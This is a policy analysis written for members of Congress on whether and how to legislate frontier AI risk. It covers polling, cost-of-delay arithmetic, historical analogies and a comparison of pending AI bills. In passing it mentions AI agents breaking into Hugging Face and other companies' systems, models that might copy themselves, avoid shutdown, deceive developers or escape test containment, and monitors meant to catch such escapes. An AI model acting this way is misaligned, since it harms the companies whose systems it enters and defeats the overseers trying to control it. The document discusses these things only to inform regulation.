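Committees could learn more by asking witnesses what would change their minds than by asking them to put a percentage on the risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought worried and skeptical forecasters together. Theoretical arguments typically did not persuade the skeptics, but they said they would reconsider if evaluators showed that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Members could ask a witness who dismisses the danger what would change their mind,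 then compare the answer with the incidents of 2026.

### What the public wants

The figure of 91 percent support for AI guardrails comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The university surveyed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, about two weeks after Coxon's posts, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Seventy-four percent thought it very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, and 17 percent somewhat important. Because "guardrails" is vague, a parent who wants safer chatbots and an activist who wants to ban superintelligence could both call them important.

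Another of the poll's results is a better guide to legislation because it concerns a specific duty and a possible drawback. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Support might have been lower if the question had mentioned falling behind China, since 69 percent also thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when Fox News gave registered voters that choice in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

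Quinnipiac also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The White House accord, which came two days after the interviews ended, relies heavily on those leaders. The result suggests that voluntary promises will not satisfy many voters, but it is not evidence about whether the companies will keep those promises.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. Quinnipiac gave respondents four choices, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Yet a year earlier the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, had reported that just under two-thirds of adults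 supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. The likelier explanation for the difference is that many people who would accept a pause prefer a slowdown when a poll offers one, although opinion may have changed in between. Senator Sanders can accurately say that nearly eight in ten Americans want to slow or stop AI development, but only three in ten chose to stop it, the option closest to his bill.

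Concern about the speed of AI development crosses party lines. In late September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, according to a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Groups that campaign for regulation get similar results. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered, but the institute chose those alternatives, so the independent polls are safer to cite.

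These results amount to a democratic mandate for some kind of safety law, but voters have little confidence in the people who would write and enforce it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of registered voters doubted the federal government could regulate AI properly. Labow reports that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle it well. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, shares their doubts. According to Newsweek, he wrote that technology companies fund politicians and that "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it".

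Polls measure how worried people are about AI, but Congress cannot learn from them how dangerous it is. In Quinnipiac's survey, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a major AI disaster was, the public put the odds at only about half of what the experts did. Opinion can also stay the same while the evidence changes. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

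## Whether waiting would bring knowledge in time

With more time, researchers might be able to tell Congress how dangerous AI is. That is the most respectable reason to wait, but it depends on the evidence arriving before the harm does. A simple calculation shows which facts the answer to this evidence dilemma depends on, though it cannot settle the dilemma. Congress has faced the same choice with chemicals, gene splicing and atomic energy, and it handled each differently.

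### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose Congress is considering a rule that would make one kind of AI disaster less likely. Five quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the severe risk is real
- h, the chance of a disaster in any one year if the risk is real
- r, the share of the expected loss that the rule would prevent
- L, the loss from a disaster, in dollars
- C, the yearly cost of the rule, including useful products that arrive late or never

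A year without the rule has an expected cost of p × h × r × L and saves C. A legislator who goes by expected costs should act if p × h × r × L is larger than C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 10 percent, h is 5 percent, r is 40 percent and L is $1 trillion. The chance of a disaster in a given year is then 0.5 percent, and the expected loss is $5 billion. The rule would prevent 40 percent of that loss, so a year's delay costs $2 billion. If the rule costs $1 billion a year, Congress should act, because waiting loses the country a net $1 billion. If the rule costs $5 billion a year, waiting saves a net $3 billion.

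With the other numbers fixed, the $1 billion rule is worth having if p is above 5 percent, and the $5 billion rule if p is above 25 percent. Two members who both put p at 10 percent can therefore vote differently if they disagree about what the rule would cost. New evidence about the danger should change a member's vote only if it moves p across the threshold for the cost that member expects.

The cost of a rule, C, depends heavily on the kind of duty it imposes. If compliance costs a large developer $15 million a year, six developers would spend $90 million a year. At that cost, with the other numbers unchanged, a rule would pay for itself if it prevented 1.8 percent of the expected loss. A duty to report accidents might plausibly do that. Pre-release approval would probably prevent more, but its cost would also include whatever hospitals, businesses and researchers lost while they waited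 for each model.

The size of the loss matters even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median answers implied a 16 to 18 percent chance by 2031 of an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. That is about 3.5 percent a year for p and h combined. If such an event cost $100 billion and a rule prevented 40 percent of the expected loss, a year's delay would cost $1.4 billion. But an event that killed 50 people and did little other damage would also qualify. Federal agencies value a life saved at roughly $14 million, so that loss would be $700 million, and a year's delay would cost only about $10 million. Both figures are probably too high for a law that covers only frontier developers.

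The method doesn't work for human extinction, since no dollar figure for L makes sense. It is more useful for the disasters the bills define, which are terrible but finite.

### What a quiet year would teach

If Congress waits and no disaster happens, members should take little reassurance from it, because on the illustrative numbers a disaster is unlikely in any single year even if the risk is real. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, one year without a disaster lowers p only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent, and five years lower it to 7.9 percent. It would take nearly 15 such years to bring p below 5 percent, the point at which the $1 billion rule stops being worthwhile.

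Near misses are more informative than disasters because they happen more often. Suppose a real danger would produce a serious near miss in half of all years, and a false alarm never would. A single year without a near miss would then cut p from 10 percent to about 5 percent, as much as 13 or 14 years without a disaster would. Near misses did occur in 2026, and members could learn from a year without them only if they could trust that companies had reported every one. This is a good argument for mandatory incident reports, even for skeptics, who need the reports to show that nothing went wrong.

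Congress can also learn faster from research than by waiting for accidents, though the results concern models that developers soon replace. In the calculation, p is a fixed value that researchers gradually uncover, but the real risk changes with each generation of models. A legislator who waits for a final answer may therefore get one that no longer applies to current models.

Researchers could have useful answers to some narrower questions within a year or two, such as whether monitoring reliably catches agents that leave a test environment, and whether trained biologists gain more from AI than beginners do. The audits promised under the White House accord may also show whether companies follow their own rules. A member who wants to wait could say which of these results would change their vote and when they expect it. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether the member is waiting for evidence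 or simply opposes action.

### The gap between proof and protection

In the calculation so far, a rule works from the day Congress adopts it, but most duties in the draft SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months. Suppose researchers prove that the risk is real and Congress passes such a law the same day. Since p is now 100 percent, the expected loss is $50 billion a year, of which the rule would prevent $20 billion once it applied. The 18-month delay would therefore allow $30 billion in preventable expected losses.

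Passing the law would also take time. The Patriot Act was signed 45 days after the September 11 attacks. On these numbers, a delay of that length would add about $2.5 billion, and a year of negotiation would add $20 billion.

Congress could avoid most of this loss by passing a law now that gives an agency standby powers, such as an emergency stop authority, or testing duties that remain dormant until triggered. The trigger might be a particular test result, a serious incident or an official's formal finding. The agency would write its rules, hire its testers and practice with developers before anyone needed the powers.

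If there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is real and that researchers will eventually confirm it, avoiding the 18-month gap is worth about $3 billion today, before discounting for time. At the $100 million a year that the June 2026 draft would have authorized for CAISI, that would pay for 30 years of readiness. A member who thinks a $5 billion rule is too expensive now can still have good reason to support standby powers.

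Such powers would not help if a disaster came before the risk was proven. Under the illustrative numbers, if the risk is real and researchers need five years to confirm it, there is a 23 percent chance that a disaster happens first. An official could also refuse to use the powers despite good evidence, or use them on thin evidence, which was the complaint about the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026.

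Congress has sometimes failed to finish its preparations. In 1975 it called for a standby plan to ration gasoline, but the president and Congress had still not agreed on one when drivers lined up for fuel in 1979. The House rejected President Carter's plan that May. A standby law on AI would be more useful if it took effect without a second vote, though members might reasonably hesitate to give up that vote.

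### When a harm or a law is hard to reverse

A yearly comparison of costs also assumes that Congress can drop a rule as easily as it adopted it. Economists have a theory of irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area. Nobody can restore a wilderness once it has been built on, but an owner who leaves it alone can still develop it later. If the owner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has extra value because the owner can still act on the new information. This is true even if the owner does not mind taking risks.

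Economists call the extra amount quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, cannot reverse the decision and has an opportunity to learn.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this theory. An AI disaster would be irreversible, which favors early rules. But the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A developer cannot recover money spent on compliance, and a new agency soon acquires employees, contractors and allies who will defend it.

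A second example shows how much this matters. It uses the $1 billion rule over ten years, with the same p, h, r and L, and assumes that a study will reveal whether the risk is real. The table gives the expected net benefit of three policies, ignoring interest and the 18-month lag.

| Policy | Study takes one year | Study takes five years |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | $10 billion | $10 billion |
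| Wait for the study and adopt the rule only if the risk is real | $17.1 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Adopt the rule now and repeal it if the risk is not real | $18.1 billion | $14.5 billion |

If the study takes a year, waiting is much better than adopting a permanent rule, because the rule will probably cost $1 billion a year for nine years after everyone knows it is useless. The permanent rule is still better than never acting. If the study takes five years, the permanent rule is slightly better than waiting. In both cases, the best policy is a rule that Congress adopts now and can repeal.

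An expiration date would make repeal more likely, but members who expect Congress to renew the rule out of habit should treat the rule as closer to permanent.

The theory also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whatever the owner did with the land. Some evidence about AI, such as academic research on public models, does arrive that way. But if developers will not share their internal test results voluntarily, Congress can learn about them only by acting, so waiting has less value and may have none. A halt, by contrast, would prevent researchers from gathering evidence on more capable models.

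The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the broadest precautionary rules, but in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) he accepts a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of decisive evidence is not a reason to refuse to regulate. He cites the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, which calls for "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A legislator who accepts this version still has to estimate C.

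In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) recommends that regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is buy an "option" to prevent it later. Standby powers are a good example. He also recommends special precautions when the worst case is a catastrophe. That is a reason to spend more than the calculation alone supports, but "special" does not specify an amount, so members of Congress would still have to decide how much more to spend.

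Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that politicians may delay a precaution without justification when its burdens are immediate and its benefits lie far in the future. A member who votes for an AI rule will hear from developers within days but is unlikely to get credit for a disaster that did not happen. Legislators may therefore overrate the value of waiting even when they sincerely want more evidence.

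Calling a harm irreversible does not settle the argument, however. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time does not run backward. If a patient dies because a useful medical model came out late, that loss is permanent too. The word means more when a loss closes off later choices or destroys something unique. Human extinction is irreversible in both senses, while a billion-dollar cyberattack, which the FRONTIER Act would count as catastrophic, usually is not.

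### Chemicals and the burden of proof

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 shows how a law can prevent regulators from learning. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing chemicals in 1979. Stephenson (2006) described the results to a Senate committee in *Chemical Regulation*, on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

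To make a company test a chemical, the EPA first had to find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment might have substantial exposure to it. The agency then had to propose a rule, consider public comments and issue a final version. Officials told GAO that this could take two to ten years.

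The agency learned very little as a result. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that in more than 13 years the EPA had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals, and had not finished assessing those. By 2006, according to Stephenson, the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 chemicals and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) reported that a testing rule still took three to five years to complete, and that companies then needed two or more years to carry out the tests.

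Companies also had little reason to look for hazards, because a company that ran no tests had no alarming results to hand over. Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but they did not have to test it first, and most did not. So the agency often had to estimate a new chemical's toxicity from what it knew about similar molecules.

Chemical industry representatives told GAO that the law was adequate. In their view, the EPA could order companies to provide the data they already had and then decide whether it needed more. Agency officials replied that two rounds of rulemaking would be slow and expensive. A program that the EPA started in 1998 gives supporters of voluntary measures a better argument. It asked companies for basic data on about 2,800 widely used chemicals. Companies agreed to provide data on most of them, far more than the agency had obtained by requiring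 it, though for more than 200 chemicals they had not agreed.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016, 40 years after passing it. According to EPA's *Highlights of Key Provisions*, the agency can now order tests without first writing a rule. It must also decide whether each new chemical is safe before a company may sell it, and must meet deadlines for reviewing old ones.

The EPA did not get enough staff to use its new powers. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency defined the scope of its first ten reviews of existing chemicals on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines. It typically met the 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals less than 10 percent of the time. The EPA mainly blamed a shortage of staff and money. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to the Society of Environmental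 Journalists' *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

Frontier AI companies, like chemical companies, hold most of the evidence about their products' risks. If Congress let CAISI demand tests only after CAISI had shown that a model was dangerous, it would repeat the mistake it made with chemicals in 1976. GAO proposed letting the EPA require data once companies made a chemical in large enough quantities, whether or not anyone had shown a risk. A compute threshold would similarly let CAISI require tests of any model trained with enough computing power.

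There are only a few frontier developers, so a small agency could examine all of them, which the EPA could never do with 62,000 chemicals. Most of these developers already run safety tests and publish some of the results. But slow procedures are far more damaging in AI. A chemical stays the same while officials argue about it, so a test completed after ten years is still informative, whereas a frontier model would be long obsolete by then. The EPA's backlog after 2016 also suggests that requiring pre-release approval from an agency as small as CAISI could create a backlog.

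### Gene splicing under guidelines

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, is the best historical case for not rushing to legislate. In 1974 researchers voluntarily stopped certain experiments because they feared that an altered microbe might spread disease. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how about 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume. They did not know how large the danger was, so they guessed the risk of each type of experiment and set precautions to match.

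The fears were much like those people now have about AI. At a discussion of the proposed rules, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that altered organisms would escape and that nobody could stop them the way the country had stopped DDT, by no longer making the pesticide. The ethicist Daniel Callahan asked whether scientists had to show that the work was harmless or the public had to show that it was harmful. Both comments appear in notes headed *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

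The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines in June 1976. Researchers had to do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories and to use weakened strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive outside. According to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, written for the Congressional Research Service, other federal agencies then adopted the guidelines and most companies chose to comply.

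Many people expected Congress to go further. *Environmental Law Reporter* (1977) described a near consensus that some federal law would eventually control the research. Proposals in Congress included licenses for researchers and laboratories, and a complete moratorium until the risks had been assessed. A Senate bill and a House bill cleared committee, but neither reached the floor.

Evidence was one reason. By about 1978 scientists had done more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment, and experts on infection agreed that the main laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not settle in the human gut. To test the danger directly, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. An opponent of the research had sued to stop this experiment, but a federal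 court refused in March 1978. If the suit had succeeded, the country would not have had this evidence about how much caution the research needed.

Lobbying was another reason. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that scientists reacted intensely to the bills, and that legislators' enthusiasm for a law cooled during 1977 and 1978. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, a House chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. Members also disagreed about whether federal rules should override local ones. The evidence was reassuring, but members did not simply wait for it and then follow it.

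In July 1981 NIH dropped its guidelines for work with the main laboratory strain, which about 80 percent of studies used. Johnson reported in 1982 that many people had come to consider the early estimates of risk exaggerated. Even these informal rules were hard to change at first. They needed revision within six months, according to Fredrickson, but NIH had not included a procedure for revising them, so they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. The version that took effect in January 1979 allowed for regular changes and for abolishing the rules once they were no longer needed. A statute without such a procedure might have stayed in force long after the fears that led to it had faded.

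The story supports delaying a statute more than it supports delaying all rules. Laboratories were already taking precautions while the evidence came in, and NIH could cut off funding to scientists who ignored them. Fredrickson thought the initial caution had been right. He wrote that uncertainty of risk "is a compelling reason for caution", even though he hoped Congress would not revive the bills.

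A good outcome also does not prove that a decision was good. On the illustrative numbers, a disaster would happen within ten years in only about 4 percent of cases, so legislators who did nothing would look wise about 96 percent of the time, even if a $1 billion rule had been the better bet.

As with gene splicing, some of the people working on AI raised the alarm about it, and developers have borrowed the idea of matching precautions to risk. But biologists used the same strain of bacteria for years, so they could learn about the next experiment from each safe one. Frontier models keep changing, so a safe year with one model is weaker evidence about its successor. Gene splicing also caused no known accidental harm in its first few hundred studies, whereas AI agents broke into other companies' systems several times in 2026. Fears about AI might still ease, as fears about gene splicing did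 in the 1970s, but AI's record so far is less reassuring.

### Atomic energy, controlled early and opened later

Congress did the opposite with atomic energy, imposing tight control before it knew what the technology's effects would be. It passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima. The act opens by acknowledging that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined" and that any legislation will therefore "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time".

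Congress responded to this uncertainty with strict controls. Walker and Wellock explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that the act barred private companies from developing atomic energy commercially and created a virtual government monopoly. A new five-member Atomic Energy Commission ran the whole program. Congress also kept technical information secret, mainly to protect the American lead in weapons.

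The secrecy did not preserve the lead for long. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. By 1953 a member of the commission was warning of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviet Union might win, and companies were telling Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that they could make no progress without access to data. Congress passed a new act in 1954 that allowed private companies to build and run reactors under license. In its opening section, Congress called for atomic energy to make the "maximum contribution to the general welfare", subject to the needs of defense.

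Congress reversed the strict early control after eight years, much faster than it repaired the chemicals law. This counts against the fear that a strict early rule will last forever, but one example is not enough to show that reversal is normal.

The eight years probably did little harm either. Walker and Wellock describe a power industry that was interested in reactors but wary of them even after 1954, because they would cost far more than coal plants and bring no quick profits. By August 1955 only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build nuclear plants. The government had also paid for research throughout the monopoly, so the technology advanced while private firms were shut out.

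The weakness of the example is that Congress loosened the law without having learned that reactors were safe. In the mid-1950s engineers still did not know how radiation would affect the materials in a reactor, or how long its steel would last under stress. The commission could not write general standards, so it judged each application separately. It would let a company start building before safety questions were settled, and decide later whether the plant could operate. In 1956 the head of its panel of outside experts said that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

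That judgment was under pressure from the start, because the 1954 act required the same commission to both promote and regulate nuclear power. One commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology at birth. In 1956 the commission approved an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit, despite its expert panel's reservations. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966 after a piece of metal blocked the coolant, but nobody was hurt.

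Like atomic energy, AI has both military and civilian uses and is the subject of a race with a rival power. Members who admire the 1946 act can also point out that Congress acted without waiting to understand the civilian technology, and wrote that its ignorance was a reason to expect revisions.

But the government had invented, paid for and owned almost everything the 1946 act controlled. Private companies own the frontier models and already sell them to customers around the world, so equally tight control would take away products that people use every day. That would make C much larger than it was in 1946. Congress also had proof in 1946 of what an atomic bomb could do, because two cities had been destroyed. There is no comparable proof for an AI catastrophe.

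In 1954, rivalry with the Soviet Union and Britain led Congress to open up atomic energy while basic safety questions were still unanswered. This is perhaps most useful as a warning to people who would accept strict rules on AI now on the understanding that Congress will relax them as evidence comes in. If members came to believe that China was about to overtake the United States, they could lift the controls long before anyone had shown that the models were safe.

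## What Congress should assure: the bills compared

A member of Congress who wants an AI law must still decide what it should guarantee. Dam rules show how much guarantees can differ. Government can keep a list of dams, make owners inspect them, set the size of flood a dam must survive, order an owner to lower the water level, and let people downstream sue after a collapse. A dam that is on the list and passes all its owner's inspections can still fail in a large flood.

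A statute on frontier AI could give the public up to five assurances:

- Government knows which developers and models exist and what has gone wrong with them.
- Developers follow sound safety procedures.
- The remaining risk is acceptably low.
- Somebody can stop a dangerous model.
- Victims receive compensation.

The table lists the proposals that go furthest toward each assurance and the evidence that would make them work.

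| Assurance | Main proposals | Evidence needed | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government knows what exists | Risk Evaluation Act: compulsory testing. FRONTIER Act: company register, incident reports within 72 hours | Computing records, accounts, incident logs | Mostly, if companies notice their own incidents |
| Sound procedures | FRONTIER Act: published framework and yearly audit. SAFE AI Act draft: required human oversight, limits on growth | Written rules, and records of whether staff followed them | Yes for compliance; no for which procedures are enough |
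| Acceptably low risk | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessors. SAFE draft: government standards. MONITOR Act: approval before release | The odds and size of a disaster | No, though tests can check particular abilities and safeguards |
| Power to stop a model | FRONTIER Act and SAFE draft: emergency orders. AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown on federal order | Early signs of danger, and control over every copy | Sometimes; not for copies already in other hands |
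| Compensation | SAFE draft: liability for unintended actions. Senate talks: duty of care | Proof of what caused the harm, and a developer able to pay | Often for hacking; much harder for a weapon |

A law that offered only the first two assurances would still be useful, but a member of Congress who told voters it made AI safe would be promising the third.

### Knowing what exists

Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would mainly inform the government. The Energy Department would test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its testers would have to be as good at getting around safeguards as a sophisticated attacker. The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. The bill makes only participation compulsory, so a developer could ignore the recommendations and release the model anyway.

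The bill would require the department to collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", but it defines such incidents too broadly for the data to be informative. They include any "loss-of-control scenario", such as a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" or operates outside its intended scope. A customer-service chatbot that answers in 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would qualify. Almost every model now on sale does something like this, so officials would have to grade incidents by severity before Congress could learn anything from the figures. Testers can already count how often a model misbehaves in a particular test, but they cannot yet work out from that count how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

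Much of the testing would be classified, so the public might learn little from it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* is still favorable to the bill. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a halt to work on superintelligence, and it likes that the department would have to study whether AI could reach that level and to propose responses, possibly including nationalization. The clause requires only options, all of which Congress could reject, but an opponent could read it as proof that the bill is a first step toward a government takeover.

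Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), officials would learn more about companies than about their models. A large developer could not develop or run a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its names, offices, main owners and contacts, but the statement would not list its models. Officials would learn about those from a report that the developer published on each release, and from summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models in internal use. A model still in training might not appear in either the reports or the summaries.

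Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident involve no harm to anyone: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The bill does not define loss of control, and the attack on Hugging Face shows why it should. OpenAI announced the break-in a day after tracing it to its agents, so a 72-hour limit counted from then would have made no difference. The signs that one of its teams noticed in late May were the most useful warning. If they counted as loss of control, the government would have received a report about six weeks before the break-in, but otherwise the bill would not have required one.

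### What a compute threshold misses

Both bills use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models to cover. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the threshold changes only if Congress passes a joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce raise it but never lower it. The official must choose the level that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones and must take more efficient training into account, even though that is a reason to lower the threshold.

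The gap could open quickly. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that pace, about 13 months after the release of a model that took 3×10^26 operations to train, a developer could match its performance with a model below the threshold.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the law is meant to cover the newest models, and that by the time a small company can match last year's best model, people have had a year to learn what that model can do. This is a fair answer for hacking, because software companies can fix the flaws that the first such model found, but a poor one for biological weapons, because a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus would be no safer a year later.

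The FRONTIER Act closes one loophole by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. If a smaller model learns from a larger model's answers, the Act does not expressly count the computing used to train the larger one. It also leaves out the computing a model uses to reason before it answers.

The bill's revenue and spending tests correct some of this by focusing on big companies, but they create another gap. A company that spent $20 billion on AI over three years but took in less than $50 million would stay out of the "large" tier. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $32 billion with about 320 words on its website. If a company like that did not release its models, it would have to report incidents to the government, but it would not need a safety framework, an audit or a public report. The sponsors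 can answer that emergency orders would still apply to it, though officials would have little information on which to base one.

A compute threshold is still a reasonable way to decide whom to examine, but it becomes a problem when drafters treat it as a measure of danger. Congress could fix the worst of that problem by letting officials lower the threshold as well as raise it.

### Following sound procedures

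Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would state the level at which a model's abilities become dangerous, how the developer tests for them, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the weights. Each year an outside auditor would check whether the developer had complied. The developer would pay the auditor, but could not make payment depend on the result. If it removed anything from a published report, it would have to send Commerce the full version. Khan found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules lacked this safeguard.

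Critics usually object that companies would be marking themselves against their own rules. A developer that always followed lax rules would get a clean audit, while one that sometimes broke strict rules would not. To address this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. The value of the second assurance would therefore depend largely on regulations that have not been written.

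The July text also does not require a framework to cover the containment of a model during testing, when the year's worst incidents occurred, although it does require one to cover the theft of weights. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, pressed for containment language and a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

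The draft SAFE AI Act goes further. Its requirements include safety frameworks and incident reports, according to Rep. Jacobs's office. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could also make companies keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. They conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

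Limits on inputs are workable now. For example, CAISI could let a developer at most triple its training computation each year and check the hardware records. Limits on capabilities are much harder to enforce because they need a reliable way to measure capability, and METR's hardest software tasks could no longer establish an upper limit for Anthropic's Mythos 5. However, a company could stay within a limit on inputs and still make a sudden advance through a better method. Requiring people to approve important steps in AI research would help with that, if they understood what they were approving.

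An auditor can find out whether a company followed its procedures, but nobody has shown which procedures keep the risk low. Airlines learned which procedures work from decades of crashes and near misses, while AI developers have had a few months of serious incidents to learn from.

### Benefits that must outweigh catastrophic risk

For the biggest companies, the FRONTIER Act also aims at the third assurance. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The House text defines this as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both.

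This standard is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected catastrophic losses, meaning the size of each possible disaster multiplied by its probability. The model meets the standard because its benefits outweigh its risk. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected losses by $500 million, but the standard would not require it.

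A court in a negligence case would often apply a better test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the injury it might prevent, multiplied by the probability of that injury. By that test, the developer should buy the safeguard. The duty of care that senators discussed in September would probably work similarly. It sounds vaguer than the FRONTIER Act's definition but could require more.

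The definition also puts no limit on the harm. Federal agencies value a life at about $14 million, so an accident that killed 51 people would count as a loss of about $714 million. If a model with $10 billion in benefits were certain to cause a dozen such accidents, its benefits would still exceed the losses. No sane assessor would approve that model, but the text gives no clear ground for refusing it.

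Chemicals are a closer comparison to frontier models than drugs are, though defenders of the definition can reasonably point out that drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks. A patient who takes a drug accepts its risks in the hope of getting well. A frontier model's benefits go mainly to customers and shareholders, while the victims of a disaster may never have used it. Since 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency has had to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs, which it considers only when choosing a remedy.

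The sponsors can reasonably reply that a rule that ignored benefits could keep a very useful model off the market because of a tiny risk, and that any fixed limit would be somewhat arbitrary. Assessors would also need Commerce's approval for their methods, so the department could insist on stricter ones. It might read "benefits" as only those a model adds beyond what models already on sale provide. If last year's model already provides $9.5 billion of the $10 billion in benefits, the new one adds only $500 million and fails the test. The bill does not settle which reading is right, and the choice could determine whether most models pass.

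The main difficulty under either reading is that assessors would need a probability of catastrophe. Suppose an assessor could say only that the chance of a $100 billion disaster was between 0.01 and 1 percent. The expected loss would be between $10 million and $1 billion, so a model that added $500 million in benefits could pass or fail. Current tests cannot narrow that range much. In its October review of Anthropic's models, METR judged the catastrophic risk to be low but did not put a number on it.

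Under the SAFE draft, the government would set the safety standards that models have to meet. Officials could base these on what testers can observe, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request or what share of planted escape attempts a monitoring system catches. Such standards are easier to enforce than a requirement to balance benefits and risks. But a model could meet all of them and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test.

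### Who judges the risk, and what follows

The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on independent verification organizations instead. Discussing OpenAI's proposal, Khan points out that a market of private assessors would have to start from nothing, and that government-run assessment might be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers.

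The main worry about private assessors is that developers would choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act would require assessors to show that they were independent of the industry. They could lose their licenses if models they had verified proved unacceptable, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether assessors remained independent.

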